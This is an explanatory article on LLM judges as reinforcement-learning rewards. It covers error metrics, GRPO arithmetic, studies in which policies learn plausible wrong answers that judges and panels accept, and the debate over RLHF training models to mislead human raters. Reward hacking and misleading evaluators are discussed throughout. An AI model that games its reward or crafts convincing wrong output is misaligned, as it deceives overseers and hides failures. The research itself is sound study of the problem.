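# LLM judges as the reward for training agents: when feedback sounds useful but does not track correctness

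## How a language model's judgment becomes a training reward

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses another model's work. Developers prompt it with a task and one or two attempts at it, and the judge returns a score, a choice between the two attempts, or a yes or no. Early judges mostly compared chatbots. Developers now also use judges in training, where the score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained attempts a task many times, the judge scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

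An LLM judge is an attractive source of reward when no program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Unit tests can show whether a sorting function works, but there is no comparably simple test for whether a research summary is accurate or a piece of advice is sound. Anyone who uses a judge's scores as reward assumes that they rise as the work becomes more correct. That assumption can fail without any visible sign, because a judge may write fluent, specific and consistent comments while giving right and wrong answers similar scores.

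### Policies, trajectories and verdicts

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. When the policy works as an agent, it acts over many steps, such as reading a message, calling a tool like a search engine and reading the result. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) formally defines it as a sequence (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H), where each state s is the interaction so far and each action a is the text the model produces next, whether a reply, a code edit or a tool call. For a maths question, the trajectory is a single worked answer. Many experiments on judges use maths questions because the answers are easy to check.

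A judge can produce a verdict and a critique. The verdict is a score or an accept/reject decision, and it becomes the reward. The critique is a written comment on what was wrong and how to fix it. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta had their judge write out its reasoning before giving a score, but used only the score to train the policy. Other methods give the critique back to the model as text and ask for a revision.

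Developers convert a judge's verdict into a numerical reward in several ways. In *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains a tool-using agent, the judge answers YES, PARTIAL or NO, and only YES counts as a pass. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores from 0 to 9 in whole numbers. The reward is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a judge that put 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 8 would yield a reward of 7.4. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a third method, which uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an attempt that meets the first and last criteria earns 4/6, or about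 0.67.

It matters a great deal whether the judge's prompt includes ground truth, an independent record of whether the attempt was right, such as an answer key, a unit test, or the state of a database after the agent has finished. A reference-based judge receives the correct answer along with the attempt and mostly compares the two, for example by checking whether "one half" is the same as 0.5. A reference-free judge receives only the task and the attempt, so it has to determine for itself whether the attempt is right after already seeing a finished, confidently worded solution.

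### How judges came to supply rewards

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea of rewarding one model with another's opinion to a wide audience. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. In the first phase, a model answered a harmful request, critiqued its answer against a written principle, and revised it; the researchers then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In the second phase, a model picked the better of two replies according to a principle. The researchers trained a separate preference model on those picks and used its score as the reward. They called this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, but about ten principles in ordinary language replaced the tens of thousands of human labels normally used for harmlessness.

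Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could judge replies by giving them 438 comparisons in which the better reply was known. The largest models' accuracy was close to that of preference models trained on human labels. The comparisons tested taste and conduct, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can tell a correct calculation from a wrong one.

The name "LLM-as-a-judge" took hold with Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheap substitute for human raters in evaluating chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In a much smaller test, the researchers showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, for a total of twenty trials. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. Asking for step-by-step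 reasoning reduced this to 6, and providing a reference solution reduced it to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it misjudged when asked it separately, and the researchers concluded that the answers it was shown had misled it. Twenty trials with a 2023 model prove little about judges today, but this judge agreed with human preferences at a high rate and still often failed to detect wrong answers in the maths test.

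Training then moved away from model judges for a while. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program replaces the judge. The program compares the final answer with a key, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward only if the check passes. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero to reason by rewarding it for correct final answers and for keeping to the required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one researcher suggested that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

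The method needs a way to check answers, though. Guo and colleagues reported that R1-Zero did poorly at writing and open-domain questions, and they listed a reliable verifier among the method's few essential requirements. Liu and colleagues likewise note that a reward model or an LLM judge remains the usual source of reward for tasks whose quality cannot be checked directly. Whitehouse and colleagues identify an intermediate class of maths and physics problems, which have a right answer but one too complicated for a simple rule to recognise. The problem also arises with agents. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a system that learns to operate a phone, with a judge that reads the goal and the whole history of screens and actions, then decides whether the agent succeeded.

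### One training step, with numbers

Much of this work uses GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps. The policy produces several attempts at the same task. The judge, or a program, scores each one. The training program turns each score into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt stands above or below its own group:

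advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Finally it updates the policy, so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small model on school arithmetic against a larger, reference-free judge. One problem asked how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The small model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, and set up the right sum, 5 + 8 + 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

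The judge received the problem and this solution and answered yes or no to the question "Is the final answer of this solution correct?" Wang measured how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" and rescaled this preference to between 0 and 1, using samples from before training to set the scale. The solution scored 0.82 even though its final answer was wrong.

Suppose this answer is one of a group of four. The other three attempts and their scores are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

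| Attempt | Final answer | Judge's score | Advantage from judge | Advantage from answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working, all correct | 41 | 0.90 | +1.13 | +1 |
| Wang's example, last sum wrong | 31 | 0.82 | +0.83 | −1 |
| Correct, but with hardly any working | 41 | 0.40 | −0.75 | +1 |
| Takes Quincy's total to be 20 | 33 | 0.28 | −1.21 | −1 |

The four scores average 0.60. Two are above the average, by 0.30 and 0.22, and two are below it, by 0.20 and 0.32, so the standard deviation is about 0.265. The fourth column is each distance divided by 0.265. For the last column, the scores come from an answer key, with 1 for each 41 and 0 for any other answer, so their average and standard deviation are both 0.5.

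The judge's scores give the wrong answer, 31, an advantage of +0.83, so the update makes it more likely. This happens even though the judge ranked a correct answer first, because GRPO reinforces every answer that scores above the average. The terse correct answer scored below the average and becomes less likely. If the rewards came from the answer key instead, 31 would have a negative advantage and the terse answer a positive one. This form of GRPO also applies one advantage to the entire answer, so it reinforces the faulty sum as much as the sound steps before it.

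Wang used groups of eight, in which a score of 0.82 earns a positive advantage whenever the group's average is below 0.82. Adding 0.1 to every score in the table would change nothing, since the average would rise by the same amount, and a group in which all the scores are equal gives the policy no training signal. The damage comes from scoring some wrong answers more leniently than other answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

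### Counting a judge's mistakes

The effect of a judge's errors on training depends on how often they occur and whether the judge is accepting failures or rejecting successes. In a hypothetical example, an agent produces 1,000 trajectories, of which 300 succeed according to ground truth, and a judge accepts or rejects each one.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 270 | 30 | 300 |
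| Failed | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that the judge accepts, here 270 of 300, or 0.9. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, here 140 of 700, or 0.2. The judge is right about 270 + 560 = 830 of the 1,000 attempts, so its accuracy is 83%. But about a third of the attempts it rewards (140 of 410) are wrong.

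The share of rewards that go to failed attempts grows as tasks get harder. If only 50 of the 1,000 trajectories had succeeded, the same judge with the same two rates would accept 45 successes and 190 failures. About four in five rewards would then go to failed attempts, but the judge's accuracy would fall only to 80.5%. Accuracy is also a poor guide because a judge that rejected every trajectory in the original table would be right 70% of the time and teach the policy nothing.

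Reports on judges for agents often rely on this kind of agreement. In *ParaAgent*, the judge matched human labels on 81% to 89% of verdicts over 100 trajectories, depending on the quality being judged. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, agreement was 90% on English tasks and 89% on Chinese tasks, over 296 trajectories. These rates are respectable, but judges with the same agreement rate can have quite different false-positive rates.

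A better single number is discrimination, TPR minus FPR, also called Youden's index, or J. In the table it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If acceptance gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0, successful trajectories earn 0.9 on average and failed ones 0.2, so J is the average extra reward for a successful trajectory. At J = 1 the judge makes no mistakes. At J = 0 it accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. Below zero it accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones. Real judges can have a much lower J than this invented one. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of competition maths problems, for a J of about 0.5. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

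TPR, FPR and J all depend on the score threshold the developer sets for accepting an answer. AUC doesn't, because it is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the group of four above, the correct answers scored 0.90 and 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.82 and 0.28. The correct answer scored higher in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75. But a judge that ranks answers fairly well can still give useless verdicts if the threshold is badly placed. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would accept one of the two correct answers and one of the two wrong ones, and J would be zero.

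The last measure compares what the judge reports with what the policy achieves. The judge–truth gap is the share of attempts the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. From here on, "accuracy" in the formula means the policy's own success rate, 0.3 in the table, and has nothing to do with the judge's 83%. Accepted attempts come from two places, the successes the judge recognises and the failures it lets through:

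share accepted = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Subtracting accuracy from both sides and collecting terms gives the form that Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

For the table, this is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11. Subtracting the 30% that are correct from the 41% that the judge accepts also gives 0.11.

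The two terms in the formula can cancel, so a gap of zero does not show that a judge is accurate. If this judge recognised only 160 of the 300 successes and still passed 140 failures, it would accept exactly 300 trajectories, nearly half of them wrongly. The gap is more informative when tracked through training. Suppose the policy still succeeds 300 times in 1,000 after a few hundred updates, but the judge now accepts 800 trajectories. The gap has grown from 0.11 to 0.50, and at least 500 failures now receive a reward. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but performance on the task does not improve. A developer who had only the judge's scores would see the pass rate rise from 41% to 80% and might well take it for progress.

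Measuring the gap between a judge's scores and correctness requires ground truth, which is missing in the tasks where developers want judges. Researchers therefore tend to run their experiments on tasks that have an answer key. They hide the key from the judge and the training program and use it only to audit the result.

There are three positions on what such audits mean for using judges as rewards. The first, which Zhou argues, is that a reference-free judge shown a finished answer scores how plausible the answer looks, so training against it makes wrong answers more convincing. The second is that an imperfect judge is good enough. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, as long as a judge accepts right attempts more often than wrong ones, its mistakes mostly slow learning down without changing the final result. The third is that developers can fix the causes of judges' failures, for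 example by making the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the policy's. Zhou also tested this remedy.

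## The first position: a judge shown an answer rewards plausibility

Zhou starts from the fact that nothing in a reference-free judge's prompt establishes whether an answer is right. The judge can only look for signs of correctness, such as a method that suits the problem or a result of a sensible size. Most right answers show these signs, but some wrong ones do too, and they get the same reward. If the policy can produce convincing wrong answers more easily than right ones, training will push it toward the wrong ones, and the judge's scores will rise as this happens.

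This claim is stronger than saying that judges make mistakes. According to Zhou, a judge's false-positive rate depends on the kind of wrong answers it receives, and those answers come from the policy being trained. A judge that erred at random would err about as often at the end of training as at the start. The second position mainly concerns random errors of this kind.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, show how much that rate can change without any training. They used 755 questions about solar-cell research whose answers they could compute from a database of 45,441 device records. Several judges marked 4,530 answers from six question-answering systems. With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of right ones, for a J of about 0.98. Without the key, it accepted 11.1%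 and rejected 30.7%, and J fell to 0.58. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, accepted 45.7% of wrong answers and rejected 41.1% of right ones without the key, so its verdicts were nearly uninformative.

Opus accepted 11.1% of wrong answers overall, but the rate varied widely between systems. It was 6% to 11% for systems that searched the text of papers and 46.6% for a system that also queried the database. That system was the most accurate of the six, and its wrong answers probably looked much like its right ones.

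### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou tested whether training steers a model toward wrong answers that a judge accepts, using open Qwen3 models and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B both answered the questions and judged the answers (self-play). In each round it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then used a grading prompt to score every answer from 0 to 1. Answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the policy on the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO doesn't use a group average as GRPO does, but it also reinforces whatever answers the judge scores higher.

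Zhou compared the policy's final answers with a hidden answer key on 1,319 held-out test problems. Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. By the end, the judge's J had fallen to 0.06.

Before training began, the judge accepted 72% of answers, while 20% were correct. Training widened this gap from 0.52 to 0.74, so most of the final gap was there from the start.

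Zhou also ran a control that used the same procedure but rewarded exact matches to the answer key. The inflation disappeared, so the judge's verdicts, not DPO, had caused it. But accuracy stayed flat in the control as well. The judge's verdicts in this experiment indicated progress that had not happened, but there is no sign that the policy would have learned more from a perfect reward.

### How large the gap can get

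Zhou gives a ceiling for the judge–truth gap:

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

The formula given earlier, gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR), limits how much a judge can overstate the policy's success. The subtracted term cannot be negative and FPR cannot exceed 1, so the gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, and it then equals the share of answers that are wrong. This maximum is 0.80 at an accuracy of 0.20, but only 0.05 at an accuracy of 0.95.

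This bound holds for every judge by arithmetic, so no experiment could violate it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment can, however, test whether training pushes the gap close to the bound. Zhou repeated the self-play with four sizes of Qwen3 on a slightly easier subset of 128 test problems, and the gap came fairly close to the bound each time.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Judge accepts after | Gap after | Ceiling |
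|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

Bigger models did not help much here, because each model judged its own answers and still got most of the problems wrong. The bound implies that the risk is greatest on hard tasks, where the policy usually fails.

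### Why more judges did not help

Zhou found that adding judges from other developers, which might have different weaknesses, still let most wrong answers through. Zhou had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B mark the answers that the policy had learned to write for its Qwen judge. Neither model had taken part in the training, yet both accepted most of the wrong answers. A strict panel, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did, still passed 55% of the wrong answers in the most favorable of three runs and 65% on average.

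Training had created much of this agreement. After training, all three judges accepted the policy's wrong answer in 255 cases where they had not all accepted its earlier answer. In 117 of those cases, no judge had accepted the earlier answer. Using the panel itself as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a larger judge that was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

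Zhou's explanation is that the judges all respond to a shared signal. Let s stand for how plausible an answer looks.

1. Without the answer key, a judge's verdict depends on the answer only through s, plus some noise of the judge's own. Judge i accepts with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises.
2. All the judges respond to the same s, presumably because they learned from similar text what a right answer looks like.
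3. The panel combines verdicts by a monotone rule, meaning that one more acceptance can never turn the panel against an answer. Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone, and so is a threshold on the average score.
4. The panel's own chance of accepting therefore never falls as s rises. Even under unanimity it equals q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s), which approaches 1 when each judge's probability does.
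5. Training on the verdicts raises s among the policy's wrong answers, so the panel becomes more lenient along with its members.

A panel of judges protects less than one might expect when the same polished answers fool them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a policy's wrong answers look clumsy, and each of three judges accepts 30% of them. The other half look polished, and each judge accepts 90%. Each judge then accepts 60% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were unrelated, all three would accept only 0.6³, or about 22%, of wrong answers. Instead, they would accept 0.3³ of the clumsy half and 0.9³ of the polished half, which averages to 38%. If training made every wrong answer look polished, the panel would accept 73%.

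The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions can be challenged. A judge that ran a program, or worked out its own answer before using the policy's, would draw on something other than s. The argument also assumes that the policy can make its wrong answers plausible enough for every judge, which may be harder in some tasks than in school arithmetic.

Zhou's data fit the argument only loosely. On wrong answers after training, the correlation between two judges' acceptances ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 would mean they always agreed. In the run where the panel passed 55%, three independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have passed 47%, so correlation accounts for only 8 of the 55 points. The panel failed mainly because each judge had become lenient, and even the strictest accepted 57% on its own. That leniency still supports the idea of a shared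 signal, because the policy had trained against only one of the three.

Judges also share errors when nobody has trained a policy against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation r between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

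effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, correlations like those in Zhou's three-judge panel would reduce it to the equivalent of 1.7 to 1.9 independent votes. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Across the collections Kohli tested, better methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

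Kohli used the majority label of 100 people as ground truth, and a third of the pairs were those people disagreed on most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. Liu and colleagues found a similar carry-over between judges in tasks with no answer key. A policy trained on a small judge's reward learned to write answers that two stronger judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, also favored.

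### Selection without training

Zhou next tried programming, without training any model. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The same model judged the programs, and Zhou kept the one it rated best for each problem. Hidden unit tests then checked whether that program worked. This method, called best-of-N selection, puts pressure on the judge as training does, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a wrong program that the judge rates highly.

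When the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the share of selected programs that the judge accepted rose from about 47% to about 88%, but the share that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the two rates grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

Part of that rise is expected, because a judge that accepts about half of all programs will usually accept at least one of sixteen. The gain of only two points in working programs is more surprising, because this judge could partly distinguish working programs from broken ones when tested on individual programs, with a J of 0.44. Many of the problems may have had no working program among the sixteen. No judge could have picked a working program for those problems, though an accurate one would have rejected all sixteen.

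Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. A judge can seem to tell right answers from wrong ones across a whole test by recognising which questions are easy, because those questions get more right answers. That ability doesn't help when comparing answers to the same question, as selection does and as GRPO does within its groups. On a set of factual questions, their judge had an AUC of 0.86 over all answers, but 0.74 when they compared right and wrong answers only within the same question.

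Other judges also overrated the programs they would have selected from the same 1,920 candidates. The gap at 16 candidates was 0.38 for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Gemma-3-12B. Llama-3.1-8B rejected nearly everything with a strict grading prompt and accepted nearly everything with a lenient one, so its gap went from −0.11 to +0.72 for the same programs.

Correlation between judges mattered more on code than on school maths. In a separate audit, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma unanimously accepted 16.4% of wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Requiring unanimity still helped somewhat, since the strictest of the three accepted 25.7% on its own.

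### How far the result reaches

The main experiment's accuracy was only 0.20 largely because of how Zhou set it up. The prompt told the policy to return only a short structured answer, and Zhou switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning. The same Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it works through them. With normal reasoning, the gap fell to about 0.09–0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, training produced no inflation. Zhou replies that accuracy is naturally low when a policy works near the limit of its ability. The code experiment, with normal reasoning and a success rate of 27%, is a reasonable example.

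The outcome also varied from run to run. Zhou repeated the self-play on GSM8K with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, while accuracy stayed near 0.24. The answers in those runs grew longer, until at least 40% of them hit the length limit. In the other two runs, acceptance fell slightly.

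A Qwen judge re-marked the answers from three of the Gemma runs. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to over 60% for the two inflated runs, with no such rise for the run without inflation. Training evidently doesn't always produce answers that exploit the judge. But each run lasted only two rounds, and longer training might have produced inflation in all five.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a longer training run, in which 100 steps of GRPO with a judge that had no reference answers raised a policy's accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 from 72.2% to 75.5%. A version that accounted for the judge's confidence reached 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8% when rewards were random. These gains are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Zhou's position, that a judge's verdicts reflect only plausibility. A simple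 explanation is that plausible answers are also more often correct, at least until the policy learns to produce plausible wrong ones.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team at Google DeepMind trained a single policy on competition maths against an LLM judge. As training continued, the judge's reward kept rising, but the policy's true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The policy learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried. The 100 steps in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* may have ended before such a peak. The policy in that paper also began with 72% of its answers right, which left room for a gap of at most 0.28.

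There is also disagreement about why judges accept wrong answers. Chen and colleagues model a reference-free judge as a hidden solver, which works out its own answer and accepts the policy's if the two match. Let c be the chance that the judge's own answer is right, and ρ the chance that it matches a wrong answer because both models made the same mistake. Then TPR is c, FPR is ρ and J is c − ρ. For a question with k possible answers, if the judge's mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones,

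AUC = ½ + (ck − 1) ÷ (2(k − 1))

The judge does better than chance only if c is above 1/k, the success rate of blind guessing. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the judge does worse than the formula predicts. Chen and colleagues found this pattern with a Claude Sonnet judge that solved 26.7% of a set of five-option research mathematics questions. Its measured AUC was 0.49, below the formula's upper limit of 0.54.

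The hidden-solver account also fits Han and colleagues' results, since no judge could work out a median over hundreds of solar cells from the question alone, but it fits Zhou's judge badly. A judge that solves 93% of problems with free-form numerical answers should accept about 93% of right answers and very few wrong ones. Yet when Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It could solve the problems but mostly failed to do so once it was shown an answer. However, Zhou capped the judge's output at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so lack of space may have contributed.

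A more capable judge should help when the current one can't solve the task. If the judge can solve the task but defers to the answer it is shown, the developer has to change the procedure, for instance by having the judge write its own answer before it sees the one it is grading.

### Whether training also misleads people

Researchers had earlier made a similar claim about human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and then supplies the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more correct or only more convincing. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, and the researchers replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded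 any program passing the two easiest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| Task | Source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of ratings for such arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
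| Programming | Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended effect of standard, innocuous practices, and critics objected to that description.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and published their objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). In the story task, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but never the story, so it had no way to tell which answer was right. The policy was given only the story's opening. When the critics tested these openings with GPT-4o, it judged about 86% to 88% of them insufficient to settle the question, which means the policy usually had no way to find the right answer either.

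The critics re-ran the story task with the reward model based on general chatbot preferences. In the original setup, reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The original effect therefore depended on the model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

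Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. Both may be true, but according to ICLR Blogposts, they mentioned neither choice in the original paper, and readers could reasonably have assumed its setup was ordinary. The critics re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also found cut-off problem statements in the programming task, but did not expect these to explain most of the effect there. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

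The critique does not refute a narrower version of the first position. A reward model that has never seen the story cannot check an answer about it, so it can reward little besides how convincing the argument sounds. In the critics' corrected run, the reward model had the story but still no answer key, and the policy's accuracy rose by 23 points.

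## The second position: an imperfect judge is good enough

Developers who train on imperfect verdicts expect gains like the one in the critics' corrected run. They think a judge doesn't have to be right about every attempt, because training combines thousands of verdicts. If correct attempts earn more reward on average than wrong ones, the mistakes largely cancel out and the combined updates improve the policy.

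### Why errors average out

Right attempts earn more than wrong ones by J on average. A small J is harder to see through the noise, but more samples make up for it. To make the difference in average reward twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, a developer needs roughly this many right attempts and as many wrong ones:

n = 4 × [TPR × (1 − TPR) + FPR × (1 − FPR)] ÷ J²

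A judge that accepts 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones favors right attempts, and it takes about two attempts of each kind to show this. A judge that accepts 45% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones also favors right attempts, but showing it takes about 780 of each kind.

The same reasoning applies to choosing between finished agents, as Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, argues. Mishler wrote the post for TensorZero, a company that sells developers on tools for building with language models, so this is a vendor's case. It treats an evaluator's score as true quality plus an error. For two agents,

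difference in average score = difference in average quality + difference in average error

An evaluator that overrates both agents equally still ranks them correctly, because the errors cancel.

Mishler tested this on five tasks, with 25 versions of an agent per task and 50 attempts per version. On the word game Wordle, the evaluator's scores correlated at only 0.41 with success on individual attempts by the same version, but each version's average score correlated at 0.96 with its success rate. When comparing two versions, the evaluator picked the better one 87% of the time on Wordle, but only 64% of the time on two of the other tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

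It helped that a language model wrote these evaluators using training data, with instructions to match the ground truth as closely as possible, and that none of the agents had trained against them. Mishler also describes how the averaging can fail. If an evaluator gives extra credit for polish and one agent's work is more polished, the difference in average error between the agents may outweigh the difference in their quality. In that case, more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

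### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad and colleagues turned the averaging argument into a model of GRPO. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a particular task wrongly. In the simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes during training according to

dp/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ(p)) × p² × (1 − p)²

- dp/dt is the rate at which p changes, with t measuring training time.
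- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.
- J is the judge's TPR minus its FPR.
- σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. It equals √(q × (1 − q)), where q = TPR − J × p is the share of attempts the judge accepts.

The fraction J ÷ σ(p) is the average advantage of right answers minus that of wrong ones. The last two factors slow learning when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If p is exactly 1, the policy never produces a right answer for training to reinforce, so nothing changes.

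Every factor except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so J alone sets the direction of learning. There are three regimes:

- When J is above zero, p falls toward 0 and the policy learns the task.
- When J is zero, p has no systematic tendency to rise or fall.
- When J is below zero, p rises toward 1 and the policy unlearns the task.

The table works through the equation for a task that the policy gets wrong 70% of the time. The error rates are invented.

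| TPR | FPR | J | Share accepted | σ(p) | dp/dt, in units of η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 30.0% | 0.458 | −0.096 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 41.0% | 0.492 | −0.063 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 41.5% | 0.493 | −0.0045 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 43.5% | 0.496 | +0.0044 |

The policy's wrong answers decrease about 14 times as fast with a judge whose J is 0.70 as with one whose J is 0.05, even though the two judges accept almost the same share of attempts. A third judge, with a J of −0.05, also accepts a similar share but makes the policy worse. A developer who saw only acceptance rates could hardly tell these three judges apart.

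Rad and colleagues summarise the result as "rate, not fate". Training with any judge whose J is above zero reaches the same final accuracy, but takes longer with a worse judge. They estimate that training with J at 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge, so a developer could make up for a mediocre judge by paying for more computation.

### Experiments with injected errors

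To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests and randomly flipped some of the results before using them as rewards. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | FPR | Share of right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
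|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed around J = 0, as predicted. The experiment supports the claim about "fate" less well, because after 1,410 updates the policies trained on noisy rewards still trailed the one trained on clean rewards. Rad and colleagues leave open how those policies would have performed with longer training.

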